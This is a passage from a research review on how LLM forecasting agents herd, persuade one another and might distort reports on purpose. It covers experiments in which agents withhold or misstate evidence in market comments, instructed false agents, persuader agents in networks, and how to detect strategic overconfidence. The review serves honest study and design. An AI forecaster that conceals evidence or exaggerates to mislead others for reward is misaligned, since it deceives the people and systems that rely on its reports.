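The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants listened to real songs, decided how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat Music Lab as a qualitative benchmark. When they let agents sample 12 songs instead of four, the herding shrank but the main patterns remained. The agents also were not rewarded for accuracy, and a song's popularity is a reasonable clue to whether other people will like it. A forecaster scored on accuracy has more reason to check whether the crowd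 is right.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one agent's responses, if measured in a realistic social setting, are enough to predict how far a post will spread among many agents and what share of initial posters is needed to tip the whole network. A manipulator with access to the same model could presumably take the same measurements and might be able to use them to plan such a cascade.

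### Advice of known accuracy

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes a cascade experiment that comes closer to forecasting, because its prompts include the accuracy of each piece of evidence. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, made decisions in a medical, a legal and an investment scenario. In the medical scenario, a patient was equally likely to have appendicitis or diverticulitis. The prompt gave one symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis two-thirds of the time, followed by the diagnoses of one to three colleagues who were each right two-thirds of the time. The model then chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence. Each model completed 52 trials per scenario, three times.

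The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, and a higher weight means the model treated the evidence as stronger than it was. The last column shows how accurate an adviser would have had to be to justify the weight it received.

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser | Adviser's accuracy, as the model in effect treated it |
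|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

In the medical and investment scenarios, the models were too cautious about everything. In the legal one, where all the evidence was weak, they trusted the advisers too much and their own evidence too little. When one adviser contradicted the model's own evidence, so that the odds were even, the models followed their own evidence 54% of the time in the medical scenario, 61% in the investment scenario and 40% in the legal one. Describing an adviser as a human or an AI in the prompt made no difference.

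The study concludes that uncertainty makes models follow the crowd more. That may be right, but each level of accuracy appeared in only one scenario, so something about legal cases could also explain the difference. Treating a single 55% adviser as a 58% adviser makes little difference, but the effect would add up over a long line of advisers. Ten independent advisers who agree and are each right 55% of the time justify a forecast of 88%, while a model that gave each of them a weight of 1.55 would forecast 96%.

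The models' stated confidence was fairly accurate. In the medical scenario, it averaged 66%, 77% and 86% when Bayes' rule gave 67%, 80% and 89%. So models can handle other people's reports sensibly when they know how accurate the reports are and that the errors are independent. Someone who reads a stranger's report of 95% confidence usually doesn't know how accurate it is or whether its errors are independent of those in other reports.

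### Confident persuaders

When nobody states how good the evidence is, AI systems may judge it by how confident the tone is. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, and a second argued for a false answer without admitting any doubt. A third read both in random order, picked the one it thought correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The study repeated this at ten length limits from 30 to 300 words.

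The judges sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Agarwal and Khanna measure this with an error rate that weights each verdict by the judge's confidence. A judge that is wrong on 20 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and right on the other 80 with a confidence of 0.6 has a plain error rate of 20% and a weighted rate of 27%. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. Most also did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to trick them, perhaps because ordinary questions give no hint that one of the answers is false.

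The experiment always gave the false side the forceful prompt and the true side the neutral one, so it can't separate the effect of tone from the appeal of a familiar misconception.

*CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debated questions about cause and effect, reports that a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. That can be sensible if confident opponents are right more often. But in 577 cases, debate corrected the first speaker's answer when it was wrong and held with more than 90% confidence.

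Other work that Hashemi and colleagues review suggests that errors spread more easily than corrections. Qu and colleagues found that wrong answers from peers did more harm than right ones did good. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that methods for making them resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to right ones too.

### Persuasion through a network

An exaggerated report can also reach people who never saw the original, because others pass it on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) traces this spread in 4,400 simulations of small social networks, covering four models, five networks of 18 to 42 agents and 55 policy statements. Over ten rounds, either one agent argued for a statement or two agents argued opposite sides, while the rest posted, commented and shared. After each round, the researchers measured the remaining agents' positions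 on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

A lone persuader was usually effective. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved at least 0.10 towards its position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two persuaders, each extra post that an agent saw from one of them was associated with a shift of between 0.0025 and 0.0069 towards that persuader's position. An agent saw roughly 50 posts from each persuader over a run, which corresponds to a total shift of between 0.16 and 0.32.

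Agents with no instructions to persuade anyone also spread the message. Their relaying of the opposing persuader's posts was associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. These associations may not be causal, since agents who saw more of a persuader's posts may have differed in other ways. With only one persuader, most agents moved, but the number of posts an agent saw didn't reliably predict how far it moved.

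Someone reading the agents' messages to find out who had influenced whom would have missed most of this change in opinion, because only 0.18% of the messages reversed an earlier position and 12.4% softened one. But these were opinions about policy, which no later event would prove right or wrong.

### When herding shrinks

Some of the herding in these experiments may come from the way researchers present other agents' views. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a modified version of an experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which a model answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had picked each option. In the new version, the model had to work out the others' opinions from a round-table discussion. Across 2,152 observations, the odds that the model changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the explicit counts as with the discussion.

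The same paper suggests that models may follow the crowd because they recognise the experiment. Six recent models read the instructions from 576 simulation studies and identified each study's purpose 65.2% of the time. A model that has read about classic conformity experiments may produce the expected result.

This is reassuring about AI systems that discuss a question in words, but less so about markets and forecasting sites, where people and agents see a bare number. The version of the experiment with explicit counts is more realistic for those settings.

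### AI forecasters that read each other's forecasts

Experiments with real forecasting questions have mostly used honest forecasts. They show how models respond to earlier reports, but not how much an exaggerated report from a trusted source would change their forecasts.

Models have good reason to follow market prices, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models' forecasts with the prices in their prompts, for outcomes that later happened, and finds that most models stayed close to the price but were less extreme. The models rarely gave almost certain forecasts, even when the price implied near certainty. A model that does this would partly correct an inflated price, but it would also lose some of the information in a price that was not inflated.

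*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that adding the human forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement for three DeepSeek R1 models. The test examined how models revise a forecast after news, which may be why the human forecast helped less than the market price does on ForecastBench.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI forecasters answer 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The members of each group first forecast separately. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, criticised them and gave a new forecast. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one model. The members had either the same background information or a different piece each. The table gives the log loss of each group's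 median forecast, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Same model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Reading other models' forecasts improved results by about 4%, while reading forecasts from copies of the same model didn't help. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Calibration didn't clearly get better or worse, so a single round of honest exchange didn't cause confidence to escalate. The background information did not improve even the separate forecasts, so the experiment provides little evidence about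 what happens when models have valuable private information to share.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found more herding when every agent read the same documents. On one question, agents who had all read the same misleading document converged on a forecast with a Brier score of 0.46. When the agents had partly different documents, one agent kept an independent view, and its argument improved the panel's score to 0.07. Across 250 questions from Polymarket, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same evidence. Li and colleagues argue that sharing a bare probability worsens herding, because it pulls other agents towards it without showing the evidence behind it. Agents in their system therefore see each other's arguments and sources but not each other's probabilities.

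A group can also become more confident without anyone exaggerating. In standard models of opinion, people move towards the average of their neighbours, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme starting opinion. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that AI agents sometimes exceed that limit. They had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Over five further rounds, each copy saw one neighbour's probabilities and revised its own. They tested three models on ten diseases, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 90 runs.

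To explain the results, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden belief, or anchor, to the usual rule. If *x* is an agent's current probability, *y* its neighbour's and *a* its anchor, the next probability is

*x* + α(*y* − *x*) + β(*a* − *x*).

Here α is the pull of the neighbour and β is the pull of the anchor, with β estimated at about 0.35 for all three models. If two agents report 60% but have anchors at 90%, each moves to about 70% in the next round, although neither has received a number above 60%. For Llama 3.1 70B, this rule explained 44% of the variation in how agents moved in runs not used to fit it, compared with about 5% for the standard rules. For Qwen3 32B it did about as well as the standard rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Where the rule holds, rising confidence in a group isn't evidence that someone inflated an early report.

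### Many agents, few independent opinions

When several forecasts agree, a follower has to judge how much separate evidence they represent. AI forecasters make such similar errors that a follower can easily count the same information twice, as Bob did with the shared article.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the problem with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, and the correlation between the errors of any two honest ones was about 0.70. If *N* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

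*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten agents this comes to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. In their tests, accuracy stayed flat from five agents to 40.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Between models from different families, the correlation was 0.40. At that level, ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. TruthfulQA probably exaggerates the overlap because its questions draw on misconceptions that all these models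 have read.

Larger models make similar errors on real forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That figure overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters with unrelated evidence both say about 50% every time, they will miss by about 50 percentage points in the same direction on each question, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

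If one such model follows an inflated report, the others are therefore likely to follow it too. A reader who takes their agreement as confirmation is counting one mistake several times.

### Markets and debates with deliberately false agents

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with agents instructed to bet against the truth. They compared a debate, in which the agents exchanged arguments, with an LMSR market, in which the agents traded in random order for three rounds per question. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer. Guessing would be right half the time, and an honest agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

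| Honest agents | False agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when most agents were honest, but it fell below chance when nine in ten were not. The market's accuracy fell sooner but then levelled off. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than other agents can correct them, while an LMSR trader has to pay more and more to push the price against a strong consensus. The margins of error are wide, up to 11 points for the debates, and the market's advantage is clear only with nine false agents. The paper also reports 67.6% accuracy for a market with no false agents, so even an entirely honest market did no better than one agent alone.

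These markets don't test the theory of strategic reporting, because the agents followed a simple betting rule instead of choosing trades to maximise profit. When an agent's confidence in an answer was higher than the price, it spent a share of its money equal to the difference. An agent with $100 that was 95% confident and saw a price of 50% would spend $45, moving the price to about 68%. A profit-maximising trader who cared only about the current trade would keep buying until the price reached 95% or the money ran out. The agents' confidence was also nearly always between 90% and 100%, so little could be learned from their bets about how strong their evidence was.

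In one variation, the false agents followed a rule not to trade when the price already strongly favoured the honest answer. They skipped about 45% of their trades, and accuracy rose from 55% to 77% with eight false agents and from 58% to 75% with nine. The agents held back because their rule required it, although Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves. Huang and Shoham's manipulator, who doesn't mind losing money, would have kept trading.

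### Have human crowds followed AI forecasts?

If people consult chatbots before they forecast, the models' shared errors could spread to human crowds. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to check whether the crowd had moved towards language models' predictions.

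The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But a crowd moves towards the truth as it learns more, and so do models that are often right, so the two could converge without the crowd following the models. Once Spiro accounted for how each question turned out, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points closer for every 10 points between it and the models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

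The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. It also covers a period when few forecasters can have regularly asked a chatbot. Spiro ran the models in 2025, so their forecasts may not match those ChatGPT would have given people in early 2023.

A second comparison also found no sign of influence. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate on the same kinds of questions as the models do (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics), which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, although with only five topics that change could easily be chance.

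Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to these models, because the crowd's Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). A human crowd has much more reason to defer to the best AI forecasters of late 2026.

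## Do AI forecasters distort their reports on purpose?

A strategic forecaster would distort its report because it expected to gain, whereas Begin and colleagues' false agents bet against the truth because they were instructed to. The closest test of whether AI agents distort their reports for gain is a large trading experiment from 2026. Its agents often kept their evidence out of their public messages, but there is little sign that they planned their trades around other agents' reactions. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

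### Three AI traders in an LMSR market

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI agents different evidence about whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million and had them trade on the question in turn under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Every agent knew how the facts determined the answer and which facts each agent knew. Together, the agents always had enough evidence to settle the question.

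The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so each agent traded once, twice or three times. In half of the markets, the agents' instructions were to maximise their profit in the current round only. In the rest, they were to maximise their profit over all rounds and consider how a trade would affect the others' beliefs. At every turn, an agent wrote a note that only it would see later, and in half of the markets it could also post a public comment.

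Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from a very small Gemma 3 to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Another 1,728 markets used the same models, which first received a summary of the earlier results as feedback. In April 2026, Galanis added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The January columns below cover the markets without feedback.

| Version | The answer is yes if | Facts each trader knows | Median probability on the right answer, January | Markets that ended within 10 points of the truth, January | Same, April |
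|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true (all are) | one | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are true (one is false) | one | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are true (all are) | one | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | exactly two are true (all three are) | two | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

In the Very Hard version, every trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether the other one is true, so the first trader should leave the price at 50%. The others can then infer that the first trader didn't see two false facts. If the third fact were false, the second trader could now work out that the answer was yes and would push the price to 100%. When the second trader also stays at 50%, the third trader can infer that all three facts are true and that the answer is no. Few teams managed this, and two-thirds of the April markets ended near 50%, although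 the newer models were confidently wrong less often than the January ones.

A forecaster who wants to mislead others needs the same skill, because it has to predict how they will interpret its report.

The instruction to think ahead had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price. In the Very Hard markets, where the median log error was 0.69, Galanis estimates that the experiment could have detected a change of 0.36. We can't tell from this result whether the agents behaved strategically, because the questions were all separable, so in theory the price should end up right even if traders mislead each other along the way. Galanis therefore also looked at what the agents wrote.

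### Distorted messages

The agents' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40. Private notes were longer on average in 99% of the markets with comments, which Galanis calls information hoarding. But a difference in length is weak evidence that an agent is hiding anything. The private note is the agent's only record of its earlier reasoning, so the agent has good reason to put its calculations there.

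For a second measure, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the traders, judged whether each public comment revealed the agent's evidence, withheld it or stated the opposite. In one market, an agent that knew its fact was true announced that the chance of a yes was well above 50% but didn't say why. Galanis puts the three categories on a single scale of deception, so a higher score can mean more withholding or more lying.

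The instruction to think ahead had no effect on how deceptive the comments were. The summary of earlier results multiplied the odds of a more deceptive comment by about 2.4 and widened the gap in length by 15 words.

The agents may have learned to compete harder. The summary listed each trader's intelligence score and appeared under a heading that mentioned strategy. But it also stated that public comments had no effect on the market's accuracy, which an agent might take as a reason not to explain itself. Galanis ran these markets after the others, instead of randomly assigning the summary within one batch, and so treats the result as an association.

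The timing of the agents' honesty is more informative. The table, calculated from Galanis's estimates, shows the odds that a comment in a nine-round market withheld or misstated evidence.

| Round | Trader | Will this trader trade again? | Odds of concealment, compared with round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | Second | Yes | 0.68 |
| 3 | Third | Yes | 0.52 |
| 4 | First | Yes | 0.89 |
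| 5 | Second | Yes | 0.85 |
| 6 | Third | Yes | 0.54 |
| 7 | First | No | 0.83 |
| 8 | Second | No | 0.94 |
| 9 | Third | No | 0.62 |

An agent that plans ahead to profit from its evidence has a reason to hide it until its own last trade. But the third trader revealed more in rounds 3 and 6, when it still had trades to come, and the first two traders did not reveal significantly more on their last turns than in round 1. Galanis concludes that the agents imitated a familiar pattern, in which players reveal more as a game ends, without working out when their own last trade would come.

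The third trader's early openness is the better evidence for this. A trader neither gains nor loses by revealing evidence on its last turn, so even a good planner might stay silent then.

Galanis also suggests that the agents treated 3, 6 and 9 as possible final rounds. But the sample prompt in the paper states only the length of the current market, so an agent in a nine-round market had little reason to expect it to end after three. The third trader always trades in those rounds, as Galanis acknowledges, and trading third may explain the pattern. The third trader was more open than the first even in three-round markets, where each agent trades only once and so has no reason to save evidence. On either explanation, the agents weren't adjusting their openness to the number of turns they had left.

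This analysis covers only the January models. Galanis did not repeat it for the three stronger models tested in April.

### Distorted trades

In an LMSR market, an agent's forecast is the market price after it trades, so strategic overconfidence would have to show up in its trades. An agent could keep its evidence out of its comments and still trade honestly, and the others could then infer the evidence from the price.

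The longer markets did give agents a reason to distort their trades. The facts were independent of each other and jointly determined the answer, and evidence of this kind rewards traders for withholding what they know. Suppose an Easy market opens at 50% and lasts six rounds, and the first trader knows that its fact is true. If it moves the price to 75%, it expects to earn about £13 and has nothing to correct later. If it leaves the price alone and the others trade honestly on their own facts, there is a 50% chance that those facts conflict and the price returns to 50%. The first trader then knows that the answer is yes and can earn about £69 by moving the price to 100%, so waiting earns about £35 on average.

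The more capable teams don't seem to have waited. In the Easy and Medium markets, their prices closely followed the path that honest trading in each round would produce. That comparison pools markets of different lengths, including three-round markets where honesty is the best strategy, so it could hide some waiting in the longer ones. Telling agents to think ahead also made no significant difference to how much they traded or earned, although these are crude measures of strategy.

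Galanis compares prices with this honest path, not with each trader's stated belief. An appendix excerpt from a six-round Easy market shows why the comparison with stated beliefs matters. The prompt told the agents to think ahead. The first agent knew that its fact was true, and in its private note it correctly put the chance of a yes at 75%. It then bought 534 shares, which pushed the price from 50% to 99.5%.

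The trade was probably an arithmetic mistake, although from the outside it looks exactly like strategic overconfidence. In its note, the agent described a price of 99.5% as still below its belief of 75%. Buying about 110 shares would have taken the price to 75%. By its own estimate, the agent gave up an expected profit of £13 for an expected loss of £65.

The note also said that the purchase would put the agent in a good position for later rounds, so some strategic motive is possible. But the agent's second turn makes a plan less likely. By then, the other two agents had bought 500 shares each at almost 100%. The first agent wrote that the price was far above its own 75%, and that the others might be overconfident because of its large purchase. Alice would have sold at that point. Given its stated belief, the agent could have expected to gain more than £300 by selling until the price fell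 back to 75%, but it did nothing.

One market can't show how common such mistakes were, but the overall results suggest that many trades were poor. In the first 1,772 markets, agents lost an average of £46 each, whereas honest and competent trading would have earned them £25. Stronger models also produced fewer extreme errors. In the Very Hard version, 30.3% of the January markets ended more than 90 points from the truth, compared with 10.4% of the April ones. In the Medium version, the share fell from 15.2% to zero. If most of the extreme prices had come from skilful manipulation, the agents behind them would probably have earned more, and the stronger models would probably have produced at least as many.

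### Debaters who both expect to win

Models can also become more confident when exaggeration has no obvious benefit. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models from 2024 and early 2025 debated six policy questions, such as whether professors should engage in public advocacy. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After each of three speeches, each side bet from 0 to 100 to report its confidence that it would win.

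Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated debaters would average 50% confidence. Each row of the table covers 60 debates.

| Opponent and conditions | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates that ended with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy of itself, private bets, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
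| A copy of itself, public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

In the first three conditions, the opponent never saw the bets, so inflating them could not intimidate or mislead anyone. One-sided thinking is a more likely cause of the overconfidence. In a separate test, Prasad and Nguyen asked models facing copies of themselves to consider why their opponent might win. The models' confidence then rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with 11 points without that request. People have a similar bias. In an earlier study, US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

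The public condition could show whether an audience makes models exaggerate more, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the models in this condition were not told their exact chances. If so, the right comparison is with the second row, and making bets public changed the opening bet by only 0.6 points (p = 0.71), which is evidence against an audience effect. But the prompt in the appendix gives the models' chance as exactly 50%. If they received that prompt, the right comparison is with the third row, and public bets were 13.5 points higher than private ones, which is evidence for a large audience effect.

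The bets are also a poor measure of belief. According to the appendix, the winner gets both bets and the loser forfeits its own. If this means the winner gets its own stake back, the size of a debater's bet affects its payoff only when it loses, so its best bet is zero however confident it is. If it means the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet as profit, any debater that thinks it will probably win should bet 100. Neither version rewards a debater for betting its true probability, as a proper scoring rule would.

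Prasad and Nguyen also had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the bets with the models' private reasoning. When models debated copies of themselves, Gemini judged 11.6% of private bets and 10.3% of public bets to be higher than the reasoning supported. When the reasoning included a number, the figures were 14.8% and 15.7%. So models overstated their confidence about as often when nobody else could see the bet. Prasad and Nguyen suggest, however, that models adjusted their public bets strategically, and give examples in which a model discussed betting strategy.

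### Private, public and internal confidence

Researchers can also estimate a language model's private belief, often by measuring the probability it gives to each possible answer before it states any confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

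Kumaran and colleagues first had the models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. The models then saw the same questions again with an option not to answer.

Stated confidence and answer probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other, although stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between confident and unconfident answers, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity on new questions. The model declined less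 often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

Measures like these could help detect a forecaster that privately estimates 80% and publicly claims 95%. But Kumaran and colleagues find that answer probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of a richer internal signal, so the two can differ even when a model has nobody to mislead. A better sign of deliberate distortion would be a gap that grows when other forecasters can read the report and the model stands to gain from their reaction.

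The wording of a prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models expressed more confidence as experts, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A prompt that says professional forecasters will read the answer might likewise lead a model to imitate a confident professional, without aiming to gain anything by it.

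Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less overconfident on difficult questions when it was asked only to estimate how many of ten it could answer correctly, rather than to estimate and answer at the same time. On expert-level physics, this cut its average calibration error from 43 to 21 percentage points. Experimenters who compare private and public forecasts should therefore ask for both in the same way.

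### A test that separates strategy from miscalibration

An experimenter could test for strategic overconfidence by giving a model the same question and evidence each time and changing only what it could gain by exaggerating. In the launch example, the evidence would support an 80% chance of an on-time launch. The experimenter would randomly vary whether another forecaster reads the report, whether the model can report again afterwards, and whether the market pays by the log score or the Brier score.

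Suppose the other forecaster has a conditionally independent signal that is right 80% of the time, takes the model's report at face value and doesn't know how strong the model's evidence is. The earlier calculations then give the following predictions for a model that maximises its total reward.

| Does another forecaster read the report and respond? | Can the model report again? | Score | Most profitable first report |
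|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | 80% |
| No | Yes | Either | Any, because a later correction makes up the loss |
| Yes | No | Either | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | Log | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | Brier | As near to 100% as it can go and still learn from the response |

A miscalibrated model would overstate its forecast by about the same amount in every row. A model that merely sounds more confident in front of others would exaggerate in all of the last three rows, even though exaggeration loses money in two of them. A strategic model would exaggerate clearly in the last row, but not in the third or fourth. On its second turn, it would also correct the other forecaster's number to about 94% if the other's signal was favourable and to 50% if it was not, a correction that a miscalibrated model would have no reason to make.

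The experimenter would need private forecasts for comparison and should get them from separate copies of the model, since a model that has just given one number may repeat it. Each copy would see the same evidence, be scored with a proper scoring rule and be told that no other forecaster would see its answer. The experimenter should also ask for a probability instead of a number of shares, to avoid arithmetic mistakes like the one in Galanis's example.

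Honesty in the last row would be hard to interpret, since a model might tell the truth only because it hadn't noticed that lying would increase its reward. Galanis makes a similar point about messages, noting that the experiment can't show whether agents were unable or unwilling to use more complex deception. Showing some copies of the model the expected reward for each possible report would help tell these explanations apart. If a model starts exaggerating once it sees these figures, it was willing to exaggerate but hadn't worked out that doing so would increase its reward. If it stays honest, either it isn't trying to maximise its reward or it puts some value on honesty.

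The existing studies each cover part of this test.

| Part of the test | Galanis | Prasad and Nguyen | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | January and April 2026 sets | 2024 to early 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Same question and evidence across conditions | Yes | Same topics, but the arguments vary | Yes |
| Audience varied | Comments only, since prices are always public | Yes, but with an unclear prompt | No |
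| Chance to report again varied | Yes | No | No |
| Reward rule varied | No, only the instruction about future rounds | No | No |
| Private forecast compared with public one | Notes with comments, but not beliefs with trades | Private reasoning with bets | Internal with stated confidence, both without an audience |

Galanis's data could already support a partial test. The data include the agents' prompts, decisions and trades for every market, and agents were instructed to form a probability before trading. Where an agent wrote that probability down, a researcher could compare it with the price after the agent's trade. If agents were planning ahead, the gap should be larger in six- and nine-round markets than in three-round ones, and it should shrink on each agent's last turn. A gap of the same size everywhere would suggest mistakes or miscalibration. An agent that plans ahead would often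 do best in these markets by holding back, so a researcher should look for prices that are more moderate than the agent's stated probability as well as prices that are more extreme.

None of these experiments trained models on the game's rewards, and the agents in Galanis's markets got their goal only from the prompt. Training could produce distortion without explicit planning, because it reinforces whatever behavior earned more reward. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading algorithms trained by reward (reinforcement learning) colluded with each other. Galanis also cites asset-market experiments by Saxena and colleagues (2026), in which advanced language models adapted to less sophisticated traders and exploited them.

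If a developer trained a forecaster under the conditions in the last row of the test, exaggerated first reports would receive more reward and so become more common, whether or not the model reasoned about misleading anyone. The exaggeration might also spread to the model's private forecasts. The gap between its private and public reports would then understate the distortion, so the experimenter should also compare the model with a version from before that training.

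## Which designs make honest reporting pay again?

Alice exaggerates when she can mislead Bob and then profit from correcting him. Designers have tried to remove that profit by changing how they pay forecasters, hiding early reports, or limiting how far one trade can move the price. Ban proposes three payment rules: pay everyone for the final forecast, count only each forecaster's lowest score, or give later reports less weight.

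### Paying everyone for the final forecast

Under group scoring, the organiser scores only the last forecast before the outcome and gives every participant that score. If one of Bob's errors remains in the final forecast, Alice loses as much as he does, so she has no reason to cause one. Ban proves that a forecaster can do no better than to report honestly when the others do, and that forecasters eventually disclose everything they know.

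The incentive is weak, though. In the launch example, Alice could still report 95%, work out Bob's news from his response and correct the price on her last turn. The final forecast and her pay would be the same as if she had been honest. Waiting until the last moment wouldn't reduce her pay either.

Group scoring also attracts free riders. Suppose everyone receives 1 minus the Brier penalty of the final forecast, and that forecast is 94%. Each participant expects to earn about 0.94, even if they only repeated the current forecast, so the organiser's bill grows with every new account. Ban warns against refusing to pay for repeats, because uninformed participants would then change the forecast slightly to appear informed.

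### Counting only the lowest score

Ban's single-report rule scores each report as a market scoring rule would, but pays a forecaster only its lowest score. A second report can lower that payment but never raise it, so forecasters report only once. A forecaster that reports once under a proper scoring rule reports honestly.

The table applies this to the launch example under the Brier rule, in the case where Bob has bad news.

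| | Launch on time | Launch late |
|---|---|---|
| Alice moves the price from 50% to 95% | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| Alice later corrects Bob's 83% to 50% | −0.22 | +0.43 |
| Alice's payment | −0.22 | −0.65 |

The correction made the lie profitable before. Now it can only hurt her.

But each forecaster has to choose when to make its one report. Alice would still wait for Bob in the connector example, where her evidence is worth little without his. A forecaster that reports early and then learns something new will keep it to itself. Ban also notes that the organiser must be able to verify identities. Otherwise, Alice could make the correction from a second account and earn the same 0.103 as before.

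### Discounting later reports

Ban prefers discounting, which gives each report a weight that falls over time. If a new report has weight *w* and replaces one with weight *w*′, the forecaster earns

*w* × (score of the new report) − *w*′ × (score of the old report).

Alice now loses a lot from an error in her first report because that report has a high weight, and she gains less from Bob's error because his has a lower weight.

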